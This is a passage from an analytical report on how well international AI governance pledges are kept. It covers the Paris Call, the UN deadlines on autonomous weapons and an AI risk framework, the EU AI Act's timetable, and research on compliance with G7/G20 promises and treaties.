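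- **Published results.** The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists.
- **Incident alerts.** The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do not commit to report any particular incident to anyone.
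- **Whistleblowers.** Governments commit to offer confidential channels for employees and others to report serious risks without fear of retaliation.

The text refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but gives no date for any of these. Existing rules for reporting incidents are far more exact. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York within 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

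Incident alerts are also where a firm promise could have made the most difference. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities with one another through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026, the group said its members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved.

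### The case for and against the Paris Call

Macron argued that AI was advancing very fast and already posed "real risks to our collective security". He said the participants had agreed on three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* also reported that the participants had backed all three. Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", but this is an overstatement, because the United States took part and did not sign.

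CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak. Signatories face no penalty for ignoring it, and it sets no common limits on risk, two and a half years after 27 countries promised to develop them. The promise to comply strictly with safety standards covers only those that national authorities have "established or recognized", so it requires nothing in a country that has no such standards.

Some safety groups took a different view. SaferAI, whose researchers had found the companies' frameworks vague, supported the Paris Call, as did Bengio's organisation LawZero. They may have judged that a weak text is a useful start. The Seoul frameworks give that argument some support, because California later required large developers to publish much the same kind of document. It would be hard to show that Seoul caused the law, but by then lawmakers had a dozen examples to look at.

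The Seoul record gives less reason to expect that the Paris Call will achieve much without new laws. About 60% of the companies kept a clear promise with a fixed date. The Paris promises have no date, and several let signatories decide when they apply. The public repository is the most likely to be delivered, since it resembles the reports and institutes that governments have delivered before. Outside testing will probably continue at companies that already allow it, but the declaration gives other companies little reason to start.

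### What comes next

In Seoul, companies agreed to deliver specific things by the next summit. The signatories of the Paris Call did not promise to deliver anything by the next AI summit or any other date. Britain wants to put international AI standards on the G20 agenda in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), but that plan includes no promise of a result.

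## United Nations and treaty deadlines on AI

The Paris Call has no deadlines, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed two for AI. In 2023 he asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in November 2026 he asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He can't compel them to do either. Governments missed the first deadline without starting negotiations, but they kept two promises of their own, setting up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in under two years.

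### A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called on world leaders to conclude negotiations on binding limits for such weapons by 2026 (Northeast Herald, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

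The date was a target rather than a pledge, because neither of them could negotiate a treaty on behalf of any government. Three years was short but not unreasonable, since diplomats had already discussed the subject for almost a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members held informal expert meetings from 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

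About six weeks after the call, the convention's members made a decision that left the deadline almost impossible to meet. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) dates the decision to a meeting on 15 to 17 November 2023. The members asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", rather than a negotiated treaty, so the result could be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The experts needed until September 2026 to finish, which left less than four months before the deadline for negotiations that nobody had yet authorised.

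The work advanced slowly. The group's Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from that text. A year later the number was over 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors the issue for the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

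Growing support did not speed up the timetable. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 was their last chance to change course before the deadline year. It lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. They scheduled two more weeks of expert talks for 2026 and the five-yearly review conference for November of that year.

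In August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their call "with even greater urgency", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that they now wanted talks to begin in November. Governments had been supposed to finish the talks that year.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

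Two proposals with new deadlines were ready before the review conference opened. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is an additional treaty under the convention, which already has five. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of those talks. Løvold (2026) also noted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries, 84% of the UN's members, had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

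The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, however, so any one of them can block a decision that has broad support. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most other governments replied that those laws were not written with automated decisions about targets in mind.

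Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for a newsletter and plainly favours a treaty, followed the draft through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026):

| Time | Main wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
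| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The weakening resembles that of the 2003 information society summit's targets, but it took days instead of months. Both the United States and Russia had opposed a treaty, but according to Løvold, the last objections, to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", came from Russia. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind.

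On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

### What the new mandate is worth

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". That is partly justified, because the 2023 mandate was for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate diluted, and the ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The critics have the stronger case on timing, because the consensus rule and the disagreement that blocked a treaty in 2026 will both still be there in 2028.

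The 2026 deadline has failed completely as a target. Governments have not concluded a treaty or even opened negotiations on one. On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, Guterres repeated to the Security Council his call to launch negotiations urgently (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The delay will be at least two years if the experts use their whole mandate and the result is a binding text. A protocol then takes effect only six months after 20 countries have consented to it. The convention's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left after wars, was adopted in November 2003 and took effect in November 2006. At that speed, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in about 2031.

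The number of governments ready to negotiate on the draft text rose from 42 to over 70 in a year, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The deadline was meant to mobilise governments and could be credited with this rise. But the review conference was due in 2026 anyway, and governments would probably have tried to settle their positions before it even if Guterres had not named that year. The rise also did not change the minds of the two governments whose objections mattered most.

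Løvold concluded that countries that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments have met a deadline that way before. In October 1996, after talks under the same convention had produced only restrictions on landmines, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a complete ban by December 1997. They finished the treaty on time, and 122 countries signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

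The Canadian deadline was realistic because governments that disagreed could stay away. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way could be ready well before 2028, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons. Supporters of the landmine treaty argue that it discouraged even countries that never joined from using mines. That effect might be weaker for autonomous weapons because armies value them more than mines. They are also hard to identify from the outside, since the same drone may fly with or without human control.

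### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, as part of the broader Pact for the Future. In it, they decided to set up an independent scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and a global dialogue in which all governments could discuss how to govern AI. Both are output commitments without deadlines, so the useful measure is how long governments took to set them up.

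| Step | Date | Time since the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt the Compact | 22 September 2024 | – |
| General Assembly resolution sets up the panel and the dialogue | August 2025 | 11 months |
| General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members | February 2026 | 17 months |
| Panel presents a preliminary report and the first dialogue opens | 6 July 2026 | 21 months |

Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* gives the date of the resolution, and Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) covers the opening day in Geneva. UN Geneva's *AI Governance* reports that the panel issued its first warning in June, slightly before the formal presentation. The panel wrote that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious ...".

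Governments spent more than half of the 21 months agreeing on the terms. Once the General Assembly had passed its resolution, setting up the panel and holding the first dialogue took only about ten more months. The dialogue took place in July 2026, as the resolution had scheduled. The United States objected to the panel when the General Assembly appointed its members, but it could not block the decision alone because the Assembly decided by majority vote. Under the weapons convention's rules, that objection might have been enough to prevent the panel from being created.

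The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley was faster. Its interim version took six months and the full version under 15, partly because the British government could start work without first negotiating terms with nearly 200 countries. The UN took longer but gained a mandate from its whole membership. It is unknown whether that makes governments more likely to act on the panel's findings. So far the panel has published a preliminary report and, on 22 November, a short brief on helping countries build the skills and institutions to use and test AI. According to the brief, AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many of the world's languages.

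The clearest benefit of the dialogue is participation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news report republished by allAfrica. That can't be literally true, because every UN member could take part in negotiating the Compact. He probably meant discussions outside the UN, such as the AI summits. Even so, 111 is well over half of all countries.

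However, the two-day meeting was a series of speeches, themed sessions and side events, not a negotiation. Governments delivered in full what they had promised in 2024. Guterres hoped that the dialogue would lead to "concrete action", but no government had committed to that outcome.

### The Bridgetown call

Guterres set his second deadline on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called on governments to coordinate their efforts and "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management. It should be "globally inclusive and principles-based" and "backed by independent and credible oversight" (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

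The UN's news service reported a weaker request from the same day. In its account, Guterres told reporters that the summit was calling on governments to "begin discussions" on a framework, and gave no deadline. The two requests are compatible, but if governments have held only one meeting by November 2027, they will have met the weaker request and missed the stronger one. In Xinhua's account of his speech to the Security Council the next day, he spoke of "working toward" a framework, again without a deadline.

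The UN listed what it should include:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put all this into practice

Most of these items are familiar. Any common standard, for instance, would have to include the shared risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul and have yet to deliver. Independent oversight is the most ambitious item, because someone would need the right to examine models that belong to private companies, nearly all of them in two countries. Guterres did not say who would have that right or what would happen if a company refused.

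The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the processors that run AI models. Xinhua's report includes no amounts or dates for these measures. If the call itself has none, nobody will be able to say whether the investment was enough.

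#### Who would have to agree

Only the UN's 193 member states can adopt a framework. The General Assembly could adopt one by majority vote, as it did with the panel, but a binding framework would have to be a treaty, which each government would have to sign and ratify. The term "principles-based" suggests that Guterres had a non-binding framework in mind.

No negotiating process exists yet. The panel can provide evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to meet, but neither has a mandate to draft a framework. Guterres told the Security Council that governments "must use them to build effective cooperation". The dialogue's next session is due in New York in 2027, so governments would have at most one of these meetings before the year is up. They took 11 months to agree on the terms of the panel and the dialogue, which they had already decided to create.

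Guterres will not be there to press them, because his term ends on 31 December 2026, about five weeks after the call. As of 24 November, governments had not chosen his successor. He said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". The next Secretary-General may well agree but still have other priorities, particularly if the governments that backed the appointment dislike the idea.

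Small countries have reasons to want such a framework even without the largest powers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said they often have no say in the rules that affect them. She wanted buyers of AI services to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". President Macron argued similarly by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. He said 18 heads of state and government had now signed the call, compared with nine governments on the list of 10 November. A large enough group of buyer countries could impose such conditions through their own laws without waiting for the UN, though Barbados alone could hardly impose them on a frontier developer.

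A short set of principles by November 2027 is possible if somebody starts drafting early that year. A framework with real independent oversight by then is very unlikely. Guterres set both of his deadlines for other people to meet. The weapons target had better prospects because it allowed three years instead of one, and an expert group had existed since 2016.

### What the United States and China have said

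AFP described international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. The US administration has preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026, President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety.

After a summit in September, the United States nevertheless announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both are output commitments. Outsiders will be able to tell whether the dialogue takes place, but it will be much harder to find out whether anyone uses the channel, because governments rarely publicise such contacts.

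Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The two statements, both reported in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), differ, and neither includes a date or an action.

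US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would directly affect autonomous weapons, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. In November 2024, the White House said in writing that President Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower, but because it is in writing, anyone can cite it to either government.

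An unwritten understanding may still be useful. Leaders can sometimes agree in private on things they could not defend at home, and the incident channel might prevent a crisis without anyone hearing of it. But no one can score whether an agreement has been kept if only one side has described it, and only aloud. The first sign of a real commitment would be the same sentence in documents from both governments. In the weapons talks, which opened the same month, the United States still opposed binding rules on the subject of Bessent's claim.

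### A treaty without a date and a law with four

European governments have produced two binding texts on AI, with opposite approaches to deadlines. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, so it does not regulate autonomous weapons.

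Ten parties signed the treaty on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. To be bound by it, a country must also ratify it, which usually requires a vote in parliament. The treaty can take effect only after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the fifth ratification came on 10 March, the treaty would enter into force on 1 July.

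The treaty sets no deadline for the five ratifications it needs to take effect, so it cannot be late. It drew ten signatures on the day it opened, but no signatory had ratified it a year later. The early signatures were therefore a poor measure of how close the treaty was to having legal effect.

The European Union's AI Act has fixed dates instead. It became law on 1 August 2024, and its rules were to apply in stages:

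| Rules | Date in the 2024 law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Applied on time |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applied on time |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | In the same proposal, a delay to August 2028 at the latest |

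The proposed delays are 16 and 12 months. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were not ready, because European standards bodies had fallen behind in writing them. Companies need these standards to know in detail what the law requires. A smaller deadline had already been missed when the code of practice for general-purpose models, due on 2 May 2025, came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late.

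The bans could apply on time because they needed little more than the text of the law. The later rules depended on standards from committees of experts, many of them from industry, who faced no penalty for finishing late. This is a milder form of the problem with outcome commitments. Critics of the delay suspected that lobbying by technology companies contributed at least as much as the missing standards. The two explanations are hard to separate because companies that wanted more time could cite the missing standards as a good reason.

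Even so, a date in a law is firmer than one in a declaration. The Commission cannot move a date in the AI Act alone, because the European Parliament and the member states have to pass an amendment that states the new one. An official who calls for a treaty "by 2026" can let the year pass without explaining anything. Many guides still reproduce the Act's 2024 timetable, so companies should take their dates from the current consolidated version of the law.

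## What research says about which international pledges are kept

The AI promises made so far are too few and too recent to show which kinds governments tend to keep. Researchers have looked for patterns in larger collections, including several hundred G7 and G20 promises, 224 statistical studies of treaties and about fifty UN development goals. Their findings range from scores above 90% to no measurable effect, largely because some measure whether governments took the steps they promised and others measure whether the outcome changed. A government can take every promised step without affecting the outcome, which can also improve for other reasons.

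### Scores for the G7 and G20

Since 1996 a research group at the University of Toronto has checked every year whether G7 members did what they promised at their last summit. It has done the same for the G20 since 2008. Its volunteers choose the most important promises, search for government action in the months before the next summit, and give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. The group then turns the average into a percentage:

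percentage = (average score + 1) / 2

An average score of zero therefore appears as 50%. South Africa scored 50% on 21 promises from 2021, the lowest in the G20, according to Daily Maverick's *SA rated worst G20 country in meeting key commitments* (2022). It may have kept half of them and ignored the rest, or partly kept every one.

The formula also makes recent results look much better than older ones. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored 209 economic promises from the first 15 G7 summits and got an average of 0.317. *G8 Summits and Compliance* (Kokotsis and Daniels 1999) describes this as roughly a third of what leaders had promised. Toronto's formula would convert the same score to 66%.

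| Promises | Average, −1 to +1 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| G7, economy, 1975–89 | 0.32 | 66% |
| United States and Canada, environment and development, 1988–95 | 0.43 | 72% |
| G20, all subjects, 2008–24 | 0.42 | 71% |
| G20, digital | 0.50 | 75% |
| G7, all subjects | 0.56 | 78% |
| G7, digital | 0.48 | 74% |
| G7, AI (five promises) | 0.85 | 93% |

The first row is only roughly comparable with the rest because von Furstenberg and Daniels also gave intermediate scores, such as 0.6. The G20 figures come from Kirton's *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (2026).

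Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counts 127 AI promises by G7 leaders between 2018 and 2025, although 22 are about quantum technology. His table gives compliance scores for only four of the 127, averaging 92%. He concludes that whatever the leaders promise at summits, "their governments then do back home".

Four promises are far too few to support that conclusion. A fifth score, 94% for a promise from 2024, hardly changes the average, and five promises are still only 4% of the total. The promises were also undemanding. The 2018 promise was to promote retraining for workers, and in 2019 the leaders agreed to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". In 2021 they aimed to rally partners around a "human centric approach" before a conference. None of these required a government to restrict an AI developer.

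The wider digital record is closer to average. Nancy Scott, the research group's legal adviser, reports 74% for 22 G7 promises on digital technology, including AI. That is hard to reconcile with her yearly scores, which are never below 72% and are above 90% in several years. For the AI, quantum and digital promises of the 2025 summit, she reports 83% by that December. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) gives 91% six months later. Governments had more time to act by then, but the volunteers also had more time to find actions that counted.

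### Whether the scoring is too lenient

In 2024, G7 leaders promised efforts to make AI support inclusion and "equal opportunities in the world of work". Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave +1, the score for full compliance, to any member that took at least four "strong actions" towards this. These could include funding research on how AI will change work or working with universities to prepare students. Seven of the eight members received +1, and France received 0 for partial compliance.

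Large governments probably do four such things in any year, whatever their leaders have promised. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone's opportunities became more equal.

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) says compliance requires "conscious new or altered effort", but a government that fulfils a promise by chance can also count as complying. The manual also counts a promise to continue past behaviour as a commitment. When the program chooses which promises to score, it may prefer those that members can fulfil within a year and that are easy to research, so hard, slow promises are less likely to be scored.

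Other rules are strict. If volunteers find no evidence either way, the member gets −1, as though it had done nothing. A member that promoted AI at work in 2024 without taking any step towards inclusion would also have got −1. Scores also vary by subject, from 81% for the G20's promises on macroeconomic policy to 60% for those on crime and corruption. The scoring is too lenient for 92% to be read as the share of promises kept, but the scores are still useful for comparing subjects or countries.

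The older research included a better test of how difficult promises were to keep. Von Furstenberg and Daniels compared the G7's economic promises with OECD forecasts from around the same time, much like the trend test for internet targets. They rejected the hypothesis that the promises had neither ambition nor effect, and concluded that leaders had been ambitious and had partly delivered. But rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the promises had ambition or effect, not necessarily both.

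Their results also don't support the idea that governments keep output commitments more reliably. Promises of a specific policy, which governments control, scored 0.28, while all other promises, mostly for outcomes such as inflation, scored 0.31. Only ten promises were of the first kind, so the difference is weak evidence either way.

The study of the United States and Canada found much larger differences between issues. On the −1 to +1 scale, the two countries averaged 0.81 on aid to Russia and 0.73 on poor countries' debt, but 0.34 on climate change and −0.13 on biodiversity. Kokotsis and Daniels attribute this to finance ministries, which kept in regular contact and had established routines for following up summit decisions. Environment ministries were newer and weaker, and most government bodies responsible for AI safety are newer still.

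### Shallow promises

A high compliance score can also mean that governments promised very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras that lost three quarters of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

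The three political scientists were answering the "managerial" school, which included the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. The managerialists had observed that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They attributed most failures to comply to unclear wording, a lack of capacity or events beyond a government's control. They recommended technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency.

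Downs and colleagues proposed looking at the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A simple model shows why depth matters:

1. Two countries each have tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them by the same amount.
2. Each benefits from the other's cut, but would do better still by keeping its own tariffs high.
3. The larger the agreed cut, the faster this temptation grows compared with the benefit of the agreement.
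4. The only deterrent is that the other country will retaliate by raising its tariffs again for a time.

In the paper's numerical example, the threat of retaliation for two periods is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Countries that can't punish each other at all can sustain only agreements that none of them is tempted to break.

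Several famous treaties were shallow by this measure. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none. Their next agreement still allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts that the Montreal Protocol required in ozone-damaging emissions came before governments ratified it.

Downs and colleagues discuss counterexamples such as the first START treaty, signed in 1991, which required deep cuts in nuclear weapons without providing for penalties. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. They may be right, but their measure is weak because it depends on what a country would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. A critic can therefore call almost any successful treaty shallow after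 the fact.

The managerialists have a reasonable answer to the main charge. Governments agree to treaties because they expect to benefit from them, so good compliance is to be expected and is no sign of a trick. Punishing violators is burdensome, and usually only powerful countries can do it. It can also end cooperation that both sides will need later. Several failures described earlier fit the managerialists' account better than they fit an explanation based on cheating. For example, the least developed countries missed the target of universal internet access, but not because their governments saw an advantage in breaking the promise.

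Both sides cite oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limits by factors of three to 30. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied despite the expense. Managerialists credit transparency, because inspectors can check a ship's tanks far more easily than they can catch a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Both were probably necessary, because inspections achieve little if violations have no consequences.

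The AI commitments that companies signed in Seoul also varied in depth. Twelve of the 20 signatories published an AI framework, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the summit. Without those three, nine of 17 published one, or 53%. The promise to stop dangerous work was much deeper and had no agreed penalty for breaking it. Four leading companies later weakened that promise, as the theory of shallow promises would predict. A lack of capacity cannot explain this, since these were some of the richest companies in the field.

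### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Complying with a treaty matters less if doing so wouldn't help. In 2022 the global health lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first attempt to combine all the statistical evidence on whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They put the results on a common scale and compared treaties by subject and design.

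Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less. One possible explanation is that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to improve their reputation and face few consequences for ignoring them.

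Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from the treaty's governing bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues, and it is a bad sign for AI commitments, because nearly all of them rely on publishing documents and reporting to others.

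These findings have several weaknesses:

- There are over 250,000 treaties, and researchers have tested only a small fraction of them in this way. An average near zero can hide treaties that work well.
- The common scale measures how clearly a study detects an effect, which depends on how much data it has as well as on how large the effect is.
- Countries choose which treaties to join. A government with a worsening child labour problem may be keener to sign a convention on children's rights, and the treaty will then look harmful.
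- Governments may accept enforcement only where they already intend to comply, in which case the penalties would get credit for results they did not cause.

Even with these weaknesses, the evidence on trade suggests that penalties may help. Trade treaties have penalties and perform best, while the G20's trade promises have none and score 67%, below the average for all subjects.

Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties negotiated by more countries have smaller effects. They suggest that negotiators water down the text to satisfy everyone, as happened in the talks on autonomous weapons. In 1996, Downs and colleagues had proposed a related remedy, admitting only countries likely to keep a demanding agreement and then enforcing it strictly. This would be difficult for AI because an agreement without the United States or China would leave out most of the leading developers.

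Studies that measured change from the moment a treaty was signed found larger effects than those that started at ratification, and studies that started when the treaty took legal force found none. If legal force adds so little, a non-binding declaration could in principle work about as well as a treaty. Hoffman thinks negotiating and signing put social pressure on governments. But some governments may sign only after they have begun to change, in which case the treaty would not be the cause.

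### The record of global goals

UN development goals resemble connectivity targets more closely than treaties do. The most favourable account of them is *Global Development Goals* (2004) by Richard Jolly, a former deputy head of UNICEF. He reviewed about fifty goals set since 1960 and concluded that the record was much better than most people assumed, with some goals fully achieved and considerable progress towards many others. The most famous success is the eradication of smallpox. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967 with a ten-year deadline, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977, less than a year after the deadline.

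Jolly also reported failures, which were worst in the poorest countries and in foreign aid. In 1970 the General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid by the middle of the decade. Most have never done so. Governments decide their own aid budgets, so control over the result was not enough to make them meet the target.

Jolly's account depends partly on giving credit for progress that fell short of the goal. That is fair if the purpose was to mobilise effort, but some of the progress would have happened anyway. Jolly had also helped run campaigns for several of the goals while at UNICEF. Smallpox is also an unusual case, because one agency led the campaign, the vaccine worked, and there was a clear way to tell when the campaign had finished.

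In *The Long Walk to School* (2004), Michael Clemens assembled long histories of school enrolment and found that it tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Poor countries were already raising enrolment faster than today's rich countries once had. Yet the goal of universal primary schooling by 2015 required the countries with the lowest enrolment to raise it faster than any country ever had, so they could make exceptional progress and still miss the goal. The Broadband Commission made much the same mistake with its 2011 target for internet users.

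Progress can exceed the historical record, however. Primary enrolment in Malawi and Uganda jumped by roughly half or more when their governments abolished school fees in the 1990s, although classes became extremely crowded. Past speed is a good basis for a forecast unless someone can name a specific change, such as the end of fees, that would make progress faster.

In *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and early 2021 to find out whether the goals had changed what governments do. The main effect was that governments, companies and cities began to describe their work in terms of the goals. New laws and changes in spending were rare.

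The review came less than halfway to the 2030 deadline, and budgets take longer to change than political language. It is also hard to prove that a global goal caused a particular law. But if the goals worked mainly by mobilising money, more of it should have been visible after five years. The AI summits have so far had a similar effect on language. Safety frameworks and thresholds have become standard terms, but agreement on what the thresholds should be has come more slowly.

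### Are connectivity targets a fair guide to AI promises?

One can estimate how likely a promise is to be kept from how often similar promises were kept before. The estimate depends on which promises count as similar, a group that forecasters call the reference class. One advantage of using connectivity targets is that their deadlines have passed and the results are known.

The best argument for using past technology targets to judge AI commitments is that institutions handle both in much the same way. Governments adopted both by consensus in texts that create no legal duty, and negotiators made the wording vaguer as the deadline for agreement approached. In both cases it was often unclear who had to act, and outsiders did most of the checking, sometimes years later. These habits come from diplomacy rather than from the technology, so there is little reason to expect them to disappear when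 the technology changes.

The argument against is that the promises themselves are different, and the differences don't all push the same way.

Internet-use targets depended on billions of people deciding to go online, while about a dozen companies and two governments control most frontier AI. If those few agree, AI promises are easier to keep, because there are fewer people to persuade and it is obvious who is responsible. But AI promises are also more fragile, because 19 careful developers do not make up for one that releases a dangerous model, whereas fast growth in India could offset slow growth elsewhere in the global figure for internet use.

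Many AI promises require only a report, an institute or a meeting, which makes them easier to keep, and governments have kept most of them. This advantage is smaller when many parties must each produce something. For example, governments closed half or less of the gap on ITU's targets for national laws and plans. Past delays in meeting connectivity targets are a poor guide to how late an AI promise will be, because an overdue document may never appear.

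**Commercial interest.** Phone companies earned money from every new customer, so they would have built most of their networks without any target. Even Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Those changes favored connectivity. But a company that delays an AI model for outside testing, or stops developing it, loses money and may lose its lead. This is the strongest reason to expect promises to restrain AI to do worse than internet targets.

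ITU's failed target for electronic waste is a better comparison for such promises, because market growth made it harder to meet. The comparison is imperfect because each AI developer can decide not to release a model, whereas no single company could have stopped the growth in waste.

Some AI promises are compatible with companies' commercial interests. A safety framework can reassure customers and perhaps persuade lawmakers that strict rules are unnecessary. Many government promises now favour the industry outright. Only eight of the 47 AI promises in the G7 leaders' 2025 statement mention any risk, by Kirton's count, and most of the others encourage people to use AI. Governments will probably keep many of these promises, as they kept those on mobile phones, for reasons that have little to do with having made them.

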